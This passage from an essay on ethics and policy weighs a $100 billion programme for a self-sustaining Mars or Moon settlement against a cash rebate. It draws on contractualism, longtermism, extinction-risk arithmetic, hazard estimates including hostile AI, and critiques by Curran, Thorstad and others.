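Ignoring small claims would weaken the case for the settlement programme as well as the rebate, because both depend on adding up many small gains. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion future people would match the rebate in total value. But although the programme could save people's lives, each future person would gain only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, worth $10, while each resident would gain $294 from the rebate.

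If we compare claims one person at a time, a typical resident's claim to the cheque is stronger than a future person's claim to the settlement, even if there would be 10 trillion future people instead of 10 billion. A future person's claim would be stronger only if the settlement had a better than 1 in 34,000 chance of success. The comparison assumes that people who might never exist can have claims, which some philosophers deny.

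These comparisons are ex ante, meaning they measure each person's claim by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. An ex post comparison considers what someone, whoever it turns out to be, would suffer in each possible outcome. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, gives an example in which the two lead to different conclusions. In a population of a million, one person is certain to die of a disease unless everyone takes a pill that causes nausea. Ex ante, the pill is bad for each person, because the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex post, the pill causes a million cases of nausea but prevents a death, so a contractualist should recommend it.

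### Curran's argument against longtermism

Curran argues that, however one measures claims, contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral consideration today. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) extends the argument to limited aggregation. In one example, a donor can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average, so adding up the lives saved favours the research.

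Ex ante, each of the 100 million gains a 1-in-2-million chance of survival, so each has a far weaker claim than any patient. Limited aggregation doesn't help them. Curran points out that it would be wrong to let a child choke because crossing the road to help carries a tiny risk of being hit by a car. By Voorhoeve's test, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to a claim to avoid near-certain death.

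Taking the ex post view would help the case for the research if the 100 million people faced separate risks, because the donor could then expect about 50 of them to die without it. But a catastrophe would kill all of them or none. Ex post there are 100 million complaints about death, and Curran discounts each by 99.99995% because the research has only a 0.00005% chance of making the difference. The patients' complaints need almost no discount.

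One reply is to decide which harms are relevant before discounting them by their probability. Deaths would then count against deaths, and the 100 million could outweigh the ten. Curran objects with the example of a flight path that would save many passengers time but expose a lone islander to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If we decided relevance first, the passengers' convenience could never count against the islander's possible death, however unlikely it was, and governments could hardly permit anything.

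A more damaging objection is that the argument seems to forbid ordinary disaster prevention. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. Making the city safe would save 5,000 lives on average, but a contractualist would apparently have to spend the money on treating one dying patient instead. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept and offers two replies. One is that a government that protects many places against many disasters can expect to save someone eventually, so it can justify the programme as a whole. Curran concedes that useless projects could then be justified as part of a good programme, and that a 70% chance of saving lives might still be too low for strict contractualists.

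Her other answer is that measures such as earthquake-resistant buildings reliably work when disaster comes. They are unlikely to save someone in a given year only because disasters are rare, and the chance that they will eventually save someone grows with the number of years they stand. But we have little control over whether most attempts to influence the far future work at all. A settlement that could already survive without Earth would resemble the buildings, but a $100 billion programme that would probably never produce one would not, and its odds would not improve with time.

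Curran accepts that readers may take this as evidence against contractualism instead of longtermism, and suspects that no consistent theory can both put one person's life ahead of trivial benefits to many people and let us guard against catastrophes. People who remain contractualists have little reason to prefer the rebate, because a $294 cheque is also too small to be weighed against a patient's life. The title of Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* refers to a different use for the money, the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets.

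## What would a settlement programme achieve, and at what cost?

A settlement protects humanity only if it is self-sustaining, and it gives less protection if the disasters that threaten Earth would reach it too.

### The insurance argument

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has launched more than four-fifths of the world's cargo to orbit each year since 2023, and it wants to "make life multiplanetary". Musk gave his main reason in an October 2018 tweet, which DaVia (2021) quotes in full in *Space*. He planned to spend about half his money on a self-sustaining city on Mars, so that life would continue if a meteor hit Earth or "WW3 happens & we destroy ourselves". SpaceX made the same case to investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public. The company wrote, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as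 dinosaurs", and argued that a second world would bring "species-level redundancy".

Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, gave a fuller version in a February 2016 talk, calling settlements "the ultimate insurance policy against disaster". Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, he holds that humanity's first duty is to go on existing, since there can be no morality without people. He argues that one self-sustaining settlement would carry civilisation through a catastrophe on Earth even if 99.99% of all humans died. With about eight billion people on Earth, that implies a settlement of roughly 800,000.

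A settlement is more like a spare copy of a document than like ordinary insurance, which compensates the person who suffers the loss. Its value lies almost entirely in the human future it would keep possible.

### Two worlds in numbers

Suppose Earth's population and a settlement's each have a probability p of dying out in a given century. If the two risks are independent, the probability that both die out is p². If p is 10%, the settlement lowers the chance of human extinction that century from 10% to 1%.

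The advantage grows over time if survivors can resettle a world that has died out. One world with a 10% risk of dying out each century has a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries (0.9^10). With two such worlds, the chance that at least one lasts is 90% (0.99^10) if survivors always resettle the empty one before the next century starts, and 58% if they never do.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some disasters would strike both worlds. Let s be the probability of a disaster that destroys both in a century, and q the probability that each world, having escaped that, dies out for reasons of its own. The chance of losing both is then

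s + (1 − s) × q².

The table keeps Earth's total risk at 10% and changes only how much of it the settlement shares.

| Share of Earth's risk that also hits the settlement | Chance of losing both worlds | Reduction in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.0 points |
| Half | 5.3% | 4.7 points |
| Nine-tenths | 9.0% | 1.0 point |

Dependence on Earth does even more damage to the argument. If d is the chance that the settlement could carry on without supplies, and the risks are otherwise independent, the chance of losing both worlds is

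p × (1 − d × (1 − p)).

When d is 1, this equals p² again. With p at 10%, it is 5.5% when d is a half and the full 10% when d is 0. A city of 900,000 people that couldn't make a vital part for its air supply would therefore not reduce the risk of extinction. Neither would any settlement during the decades of its construction, so a programme that reached self-sufficiency in 2100 would leave the risk unchanged until then.

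The formulas also treat the settlement as no more fragile than Earth. A young city in a place without breathable air would be much more fragile, at least at first.

### Which disasters would it insure against?

Nobody can measure the probability of human extinction, so estimates of it are informed judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists on each hazard and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. The institute did not ask about asteroids and volcanoes separately.

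| Hazard | Ord | Specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Would distance help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | – | – | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | – | – | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | Partly |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | Yes, if quarantine holds |
| Hostile AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | Very little |

Musk and SpaceX mention asteroids more than any other disaster, and distance would completely protect settlers from an impact on Earth. But asteroids ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hit Earth about once in 150 million years. Astronomers have found nearly all of those that come near Earth, and Ord puts the chance of such an impact in the next century below 1 in 150 million. Deflection is also becoming possible. In 2022 NASA's DART mission, which cost about $325 million, changed the orbit of a small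 asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

Supervolcanoes are a more frequent danger. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the largest eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, with a plausible range of 5,200 to 48,000. That makes the chance roughly 0.6% a century. Such an eruption could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years, but humans survived one at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. The ash would not reach a settlement on Mars, but stored food on Earth would save far more people.

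Nuclear war would kill mainly through hunger, because soot from burning cities would block the sunlight that crops need. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled a full-scale war between the United States and Russia and found that more than five billion people could starve. Billions might still survive, and they would have air, water and soil. Settlers on another planet would escape the soot, but they would probably be citizens of the countries at war. If the war destroyed the launch sites, a settlement that relied on supplies from Earth could die out while people on Earth survived.

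Mars would help most against an engineered pandemic, because the journey takes about six months, long enough for most infections to become apparent before a ship lands. The trip to the Moon takes two days, which is too short. Quarantine on Mars might still fail if someone who meant to kill everybody sent the disease to both planets. Estimates also differ most for this hazard, with Ord's more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

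Distance would do little to protect a colony from a hostile AI capable of killing everyone on Earth, which could reach Mars by radio within minutes and by rocket within months. A colony would also depend on AI from the start, since robots would have to build its habitats and grow its food without waiting for instructions from Earth (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*). The AI figures are also old. The tournament's specialists expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030, but two systems did so in 2025.

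On Ord's figures, AI accounts for about three-quarters of the combined risk in the table, and engineered pandemics account for nearly all the rest. Asteroids and volcanoes together account for less than a thousandth. The insurance argument therefore depends mostly on pandemics, though its supporters mention them less often than asteroids.

Suppose a self-sustaining settlement already existed and, as a rough guess, removed half the extinction risk from nuclear war and pandemics, a tenth of the risk from AI, and all of it from asteroids and volcanoes. It would lower the century's extinction risk by about 2.7 percentage points on Ord's figures, or by 0.08 points using the superforecasters' figures for the three human-made hazards. Either reduction would be a large benefit if extinction is as bad as many philosophers think, but $100 billion would not buy the completed settlement that these estimates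 assume.

### The size and price of a self-sustaining city

Musk usually puts the population of a self-sustaining city at a million people. Roytburg reports that, under terms set by SpaceX's board, Musk will receive his full award of a billion extra shares only if Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million inhabitants and the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion.

Other estimates are much smaller. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers could provide. Larger groups do better in his model because many people can share one machine or one specialist's skills. He concluded that 110 people might be enough if they used simple technology and almost everything went right. A settlement that had to replace its own computer chips, medicines and life-support equipment indefinitely would need a far larger industry.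 On Earth, chipmaking alone uses suppliers in dozens of countries.

In 2019 Musk guessed that a self-sustaining city would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Launch prices give a rough check on that guess. *The Mars Delusion* (Wismayer, 2026) reports that the price of putting a kilogram into orbit has fallen from about $54,000 in the 1980s to around $1,500. SpaceX wants its new rocket, Starship, to bring the price down to $185 or less, at least 99% below a historical average of $18,500.

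If the city needs a million tonnes of cargo, and a ship needs five tonnes of propellant in orbit for every tonne it lands on Mars, SpaceX would have to launch six million tonnes. Launching that much would cost $9 trillion at $1,500 a kilogram and $1.1 trillion at $185. Even at the lower price, $100 billion would deliver only about 90,000 tonnes, or 9% of the cargo, and leave nothing to buy the cargo itself. The running example's $100 billion matches the bottom of Musk's range, but on these assumptions it would pay for only the early stages of a city.

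SpaceX has already put about $15 billion into Starship, including $3 billion for research and development in 2025, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. At the 2025 rate, $100 billion would pay for about 33 years of work. Some of the public money would probably replace private spending, so the programme's benefit is only the progress that SpaceX and others would not have made without it.

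The engineering could also fail. Starship has to refuel in space to carry a heavy load beyond Earth orbit, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* reports repeated delays to the refuelling test. SpaceX warned investors that its planned settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail.

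Human biology may be a harder limit. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* points to the untested assumption that people can reproduce and thrive on Mars, where gravity is 38% of Earth's. In 2023 Japanese researchers reported that mouse embryos had developed normally for four days aboard the International Space Station, but nobody has raised a mammal from conception to adulthood in partial gravity. If children could not grow up healthy on Mars, the colony would die out without a constant supply of migrants from Earth, however good its factories were. Breeding mice in a rotating laboratory in orbit would test part of this for a tiny fraction of $100 billion, and it would make sense to do that before paying for a city.

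### The turn to the Moon

On 8 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought this might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. According to *Musk's Moon mania* in The Space Review, he chose the Moon because ships can leave for it every ten days, but for Mars only every 26 months, so engineers could learn from their mistakes much faster. Nine months earlier he had described a plan to send 500 landers to Mars in 2033, each with 300 tons of cargo, and had mentioned a Moon base only in passing.

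Musk's target dates keep slipping. He once planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. After the February announcement, Aletihad's *SpaceX prioritises lunar self-growing city over Mars project* gave March 2027 as the target for an uncrewed Moon landing. By December 2026, he hoped for a Moon landing in late 2028 and an uncrewed Mars landing in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026) reported in July 2026 that he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within a decade. He admitted that the number sounded outrageous, given that only a dozen or so people have ever been there.

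Musk defended the change by saying that the priority was "securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster". That would be a good reason if a Moon city could survive without Earth. Robert Zubrin, a prominent advocate of settling Mars, thinks the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. It has very little of the carbon and nitrogen that crops need. Its gravity is also less than half that of Mars, so it is even less certain that people could raise children there. SpaceX describes the Moon as a stepping stone to Mars, and a base there could teach engineers a great deal. But a city that still needed shipments from Earth would leave d at zero, however quickly it grew.

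### Refuges on Earth

A shelter on Earth could serve the same purpose for much less money. Karim Jebari, in *Existential Risks* (2015), proposed underground refuges that would be isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. He borrowed the idea from safety engineering, where designers add barriers and margins because they can't foresee every failure. People already inside a refuge would not need a warning, so the refuge could save them even from a disaster nobody foresaw.

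Nick Beckstead, in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), was more doubtful. A refuge makes the difference only in a disaster that kills nearly everyone outside it but leaves the people inside alive and able to rebuild. Submarines, existing bunkers and remote communities already offer some of the same protection. His doubts apply even more strongly to a Mars settlement, which would make the difference only if a disaster killed everyone on Earth, including people on remote islands and in submarines, but spared the settlement.

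Refuges on Earth protect well against engineered pandemics, the hazard on which the case for Mars mostly depends. A sealed community with a long quarantine for newcomers could keep out a disease almost as well as the six-month voyage to Mars would. When its members came out, they would have breathable air, normal gravity and whatever libraries and machines remained.

Building a refuge is still difficult. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a three-acre glass complex in Arizona, but its oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump in more. The complex cost roughly $150 million to build. Even at $500 million each in today's money, $100 billion would build 200 of them, and each would test technology that a Martian city also needs. A $10 billion network of refuges would match the settlement programme's risk reduction per dollar if it lowered extinction risk by a tenth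 as much.

The best argument for a settlement over a refuge is that people would be more motivated to sustain it. Few people want to spend years in a bunker waiting for a catastrophe, and a government might stop paying for it after a few quiet decades. A successful city would have schools, businesses and residents with their own reasons to keep it going, and it could grow. But the settlement gains this advantage only once it can support itself, and until then it depends on public funding at least as much as a bunker does.

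### Could settlement make humanity less safe?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make human extinction more likely. He points out that rocketry has already produced intercontinental nuclear missiles, which can destroy cities within half an hour of launch. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Settlers would in time want independence, and might become so different from people on Earth that the two groups stopped recognising each other as kin. In a war, the settlers could drop rocks onto Earth. Deudney would give up colonisation and keep space programmes that help protect Earth and control weapons.

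A defender can reply that the missiles exist already and that space agencies are learning to move asteroids whether or not anyone settles Mars. A small colony that relied on Earth for spare parts would also be in no position to attack it. That reply is convincing about the next few decades, but it weakens as the colony becomes self-sufficient, which is when the insurance begins to work. In the last row of the two-world table, where the worlds share nine-tenths of their risk, the settlement reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point a century, so a 1% chance per century of a war that destroyed both worlds would cancel the benefit.

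In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), Émile Torres takes the worry about war further, arguing that as humans spread between the stars, they would evolve into many species with different values and powerful weapons. Messages would take years to arrive, so no central authority could keep the peace, and each civilisation would have reason to strike first. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that staying on Earth guarantees eventual extinction, whereas Torres's wars are speculative. Both arguments concern periods far longer than any budget covers, so neither has much bearing on whether to build one city on Mars now.

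### Is it too early?

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, began *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts but came to think that settlement should wait. They found too little research on pregnancy, childhood and closed ecosystems away from Earth, and no law that would stop countries from fighting over the best sites. They also doubt that Mars would be a useful refuge, because Earth would still be easier to live on after a nuclear war or severe climate change. They recommend developing the science and law first, which may take generations, and then sending a large population all at once.

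The best reason not to wait, given in Green's talk, is that humanity may have access to space only for a limited period. Debris could make Earth's orbits unusable, or a disaster could set civilisation back so far that it never built rockets again. If the chance of losing access is 1% a century, waiting 50 years lowers the expected value of a settlement by about half a percent. Research done in those 50 years could easily improve the chance of success by more than that. The risk of losing access is therefore a reason to start research on biology and life support soon, but only a weak reason to build a city early.

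Waiting would also protect science. Ian Stoner argues in *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017) that people have a duty not to spoil places of great scientific interest, and settlers would bring microbes that could destroy or disguise evidence of Martian life. Green accepts that settlement means contamination, but thinks settlers might be the best people to search for life. Joseph Gottlieb replies to Stoner in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) that lowering the risk of extinction is important enough to override this duty. If he is right, this justification for contaminating Mars is only as strong as the insurance argument, so it is stronger for a settlement that could survive alone than for an outpost that couldn't.

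### Who would be saved?

Some critics ask whose survival a settlement would secure. John Traphagan asked this in the title of an article, *Which humanity would space colonization save?*, and Konrad Szocik asked who a space refuge would be for. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, answers that humans are one species and that nobody would ask that about a lifeboat. He argues that we should first find out whether the refuge works and then discuss who should be in it. He adds that smallpox eradication benefited humanity even though the last cases were in a few poor countries, and that nobody asked which humanity it would save.

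This is a good answer to the complaint that "humanity" is an empty or elitist word. It is a weaker answer to a narrower objection, which Ćirković quotes from a group of space philosophers, that if a catastrophe destroyed civilisation on Earth, nobody who had stayed there would live to enjoy the species' survival. Smallpox eradication protected people everywhere from a disease that could have come back, whereas a Martian city would save its own residents and make later generations possible. Ćirković's lifeboat would have to leave years before the catastrophe, carrying one person in 10,000. It might still be worth launching, but nearly everyone who paid for it would be paying to save other people.

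### What space spending returns in the meantime

Supporters also argue that space programmes pay for themselves through new technology and growth. The largest test of this claim is the 1960s space race. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) studied its effect on American manufacturing. NASA may have chosen firms that were going to grow anyway, so simply comparing places that won its contracts with places that didn't would have been misleading.

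Kantor and Whalley therefore looked for industries that gained from the space race for reasons unrelated to their prospects. According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties specialised in space-related technologies before the race began. Rivalry with the Soviet Union then brought those industries a windfall of research money. They tracked the results from 1947 to 1992.

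The money raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but it did not raise long-term productivity. Workers moved to the places that won contracts, but too few to make the national effect differ from the local one. Kantor and Whalley call the programme's economic effects "only modest" in their published study, and in their 2023 working paper they judged them similar to those of other government spending. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

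So the growth record shows no clear advantage for a settlement programme over other public spending, and the past programmes for poor children that Hendren and Sprung-Keyser studied did far better than a typical transfer. But the growth study covers manufacturing and misses much of what weather satellites and satellite navigation have done for their users. Green mentions both, along with advances in solar panels. DaVia accepts that space research has produced useful inventions but objects that most of the great inventions of the past century had nothing to do with space. A government that wanted new medical scanners or better solar panels could pay for that research directly.

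SpaceX's accounts for 2025 show that its connectivity division made an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion. Most of both came from Starlink, which sells satellite internet to customers on Earth. The division that launches rockets and develops Starship lost $657 million. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, said in City AM that Starlink's profits might be "squandered on sending people to Mars" instead of going to shareholders.

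## How much is a longer human future worth?

A settlement that outlived a catastrophe on Earth would mostly benefit people born afterwards. Its value therefore depends on how many of them there would be and whether bringing them into existence is good.

### How many people could there be?

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Estimates of how many are still to come range from about 20 billion to 10^36 (a one followed by 36 zeros), and go higher if computers can support conscious minds.

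| Where people live | Assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with a shrinking population | Women go on having 1.66 children each | 20–30 billion |
| Earth | Ten billion lives a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10^14 |
| Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^16 |
| Solar System | 10^19 lives a century for ten billion years | 10^27 |
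| Milky Way | 10^25 lives a century for ten trillion years | 10^36 |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a figure of 10^16 future lives in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and could sustain at least a billion people. Greaves and MacAskill give figures of 10^14, 10^27 and 10^36 in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They multiply the number of people a region could support by the time civilisation might last there, assuming that settlers fill the Solar System for the 10^27 figure and the galaxy for the 10^36 figure.

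Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many future lives to expect on average. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to that average, so most of it comes from the scenario we know least about. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, but they also test their argument with 10^14 for readers who give space settlement no chance.

The smallest estimate comes from the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses it to argue that the other estimates measure how many people a place could hold rather than how many will live there. That depends on birth rates, which in most rich countries have been too low for decades to keep the population steady. The objection is good, but projecting one birth rate over thousands of years is also a bold assumption, so we can't learn much about the year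 5000 from either method.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every century of delay would mean 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer per second. A programme that brought the settlement of the supercluster forward by a billionth of a second would then add more than the 10,000 lives needed to match the rebate.

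Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should put reducing existential risk before everything else, including settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so raising the chance of eventual settlement by one percentage point is worth more than starting ten million years sooner. No government can change the starting date by nearly that much.

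On this argument, the $100 billion should go wherever it buys the most safety. Baum (2016) therefore argues in *The Ethics of Outer Space* for less effort on colonisation for now and more on preventing catastrophes, so that later generations get the chance to settle space.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, are less sure than Bostrom that safety matters so much more than speed, and say he gave only a minimal argument for it. They also point out that humanity could survive but choose never to leave Earth, which would waste nearly all the potential Bostrom describes. They mention test bases on the Moon and Mars as one way to speed up settlement. Such bases might also make settlement more likely to happen at all, which would be a reason to fund a settlement programme even if it offered no insurance. But an expensive failure might discourage later governments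 from trying, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

### A future that could end in any century

Both of Bostrom's calculations assume that humanity, once safe, lasts for an extremely long time. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) drops that assumption, using a model that Toby Ord developed. Suppose each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

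v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 1% a century, the future is worth 99v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v, and at 20% only 4v.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which add up to v/r. The project therefore adds

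f × r × v/r = f × v.

Removing a given share of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the project saves by the same factor. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of one more century.

A project that cut the risk by the same fraction in every century would add far more:

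(v/r) × f/(1 − f).

For example, halving a 1% risk in this century alone adds 0.5v, but halving it in every century raises the value of the future from 99v to 199v, a gain 200 times as large.

### Protection for a century, or for good?

The previous section gives guesses of how much of each hazard a finished, self-sustaining settlement might remove. The table shows the model's results for those guesses, assuming that the five hazards make up the whole risk and that this risk stays constant.

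| | Ord's figures | Superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk per century without a settlement | 13.4% | 0.46% |
| Risk with a settlement | 10.7% | 0.38% |
| Value of protection for one century | 0.20v | 0.17v |
| Value of protection in every century | 1.9v | 45v |

The settlement removes more than 30 times as many percentage points of risk on Ord's figures as on the superforecasters', but a century of protection is worth about the same on both. Lasting protection is worth far more on the superforecasters' figures, because lower risk gives humanity a longer future to protect. People who are pessimistic about every future century therefore have less reason to pay for a settlement than people who are fairly optimistic.

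How long the protection lasts matters even more than how strong it is. A self-sustaining city could keep protecting humanity without further spending from Earth, but it might also die out or come to share more of Earth's dangers. If it protected humanity for ten centuries instead of forever, its value based on the superforecasters' figures would fall from 45v to about 1.7v.

Thorstad's model makes the stakes much smaller than Bostrom's, but not small enough to make the rebate the better choice. If a century contains ten billion lives, and creating a life is as good as saving one, then 0.2v is two billion lives. The programme would need to raise the chance of a century's protection by only 1 in 200,000 to match the rebate's 10,000 statistical lives.

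Mosquito nets are much harder to beat. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 billion would save 25 million lives if they remained as cost-effective at that scale. To match this, the programme would have to raise the chance of a century's protection by 1 in 80.

### What the largest estimates leave out

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if 10^16 lives are at stake, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this is true only of a cut in the total risk over a billion years. Humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million per century to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Longtermists often put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. One generation can't make the whole future that safe, because millions of later generations would have to keep their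 own risks low too.

Thorstad also criticises estimates that consider only one danger. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from pandemics by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life gained cost between $18 and $50. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% a century and assumed that the programme helped only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. Many governments would still pay that much, but good global health charities can provide a year of life for about $100. The same correction applies to a settlement that guards against pandemics but leaves people exposed to other dangers.

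The basic model could also understate the future's value because it treats every century as equally valuable. Settlers spreading into space could make later centuries far more valuable than this one. If value grew with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add 4.5v at a risk of 20% and almost 50,000v at a risk of 0.2%. Growth therefore strengthens the case for a settlement mostly for people who already think the risk is low.

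The speed at which humans spread through space also matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled them spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, starting in a thousand years. In his model, spending on survival does more good than spending on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad assumed instead that settlers would spend a thousand years building up each new world before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% a century.

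### The time of perils

Someone who thinks extinction risk is high can still think the future is enormously valuable if they expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. If we survive it, the risk might become very low and stay there.

Thorstad adds this to the model. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk in each later century is 20% until the perils end.

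| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the period of high extinction risk ends soon and the risk afterwards is tiny. Otherwise, humanity probably dies out before reaching safety or doesn't last long afterwards.

Settling other planets is one proposed way to end the perils, and Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replies that other planets would mainly protect us from natural disasters, which Ord estimates are a tiny part of the total risk. The distances between stars might also protect people from human-made dangers, but humanity won't spread across many stars for thousands of years, and by then the perils would have lasted too long.

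Thorstad also doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will soon reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the worst dangers come from new technology, which growth also produces.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a small chance of lasting safety makes reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century after this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% then adds about 200v, compared with 0.1v if the risk could never fall.

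The arithmetic is right, and it greatly weakens Thorstad's conclusion for anyone who maximises expected value. But a small chance of lasting safety makes every way of surviving this century more valuable, including vaccines and refuges on Earth. It favours a settlement over these only if the settlement would help bring about that lasting safety.

### The total view

All these calculations count each extra life as a gain. They rely on the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, no matter who has it. Lewis (2018) explains in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that, on this view, creating someone who lives happily for 50 years is as good as adding 50 happy years to the life of someone who already exists.

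On the total view, the settlement programme is better than the rebate if it has any realistic chance of extending human history, but so are some other ways of creating people. If a government could bring about one extra birth for every $1 million it spent on helping parents, $100 billion would add 100,000 lives, ten times the number needed to beat the rebate. Thorstad notes that raising the birth rate could matter more than preventing extinction if the future population would otherwise be small.

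The main objection to the total view is that it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 units of wellbeing each, have a trillion units in total. The total view ranks a population of 1.1 trillion people higher, even if their lives are barely worth living, at one unit each. A planner of a Martian city who held this view would have to prefer 100 million people at one unit each to a million people at 60. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, arguing that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable and that every rival theory also has implausible results.

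### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

Jan Narveson gave the best-known summary of the opposite view in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Extinction would then be bad for the people whose lives it cut short, but the absence of later generations would harm nobody.

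If only people alive today count, a settlement loses most of its value, because a city on Mars would not save the people on Earth. But that doesn't make the rebate the best choice. A safeguard on Earth that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 800,000 would save, on average, 10,000 of the eight billion people now alive, which would match the rebate.

Bostrom describes an exception. If medicine could halt ageing soon enough, some people alive today might live to enjoy the settlement of space. Speed would then matter as well as safety, because people would die while waiting. But someone who took this possibility seriously would have more reason to pay for research on ageing than for a city on Mars.

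Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so we would not have existed if our parents had conceived at another time. A $100 billion programme would change where engineers live and whom they meet, and so which children are born. After enough generations, the rebate and the settlement programme would lead to populations with almost nobody in common. Hardly anyone in the distant future could then say that either choice had made them better or worse off.

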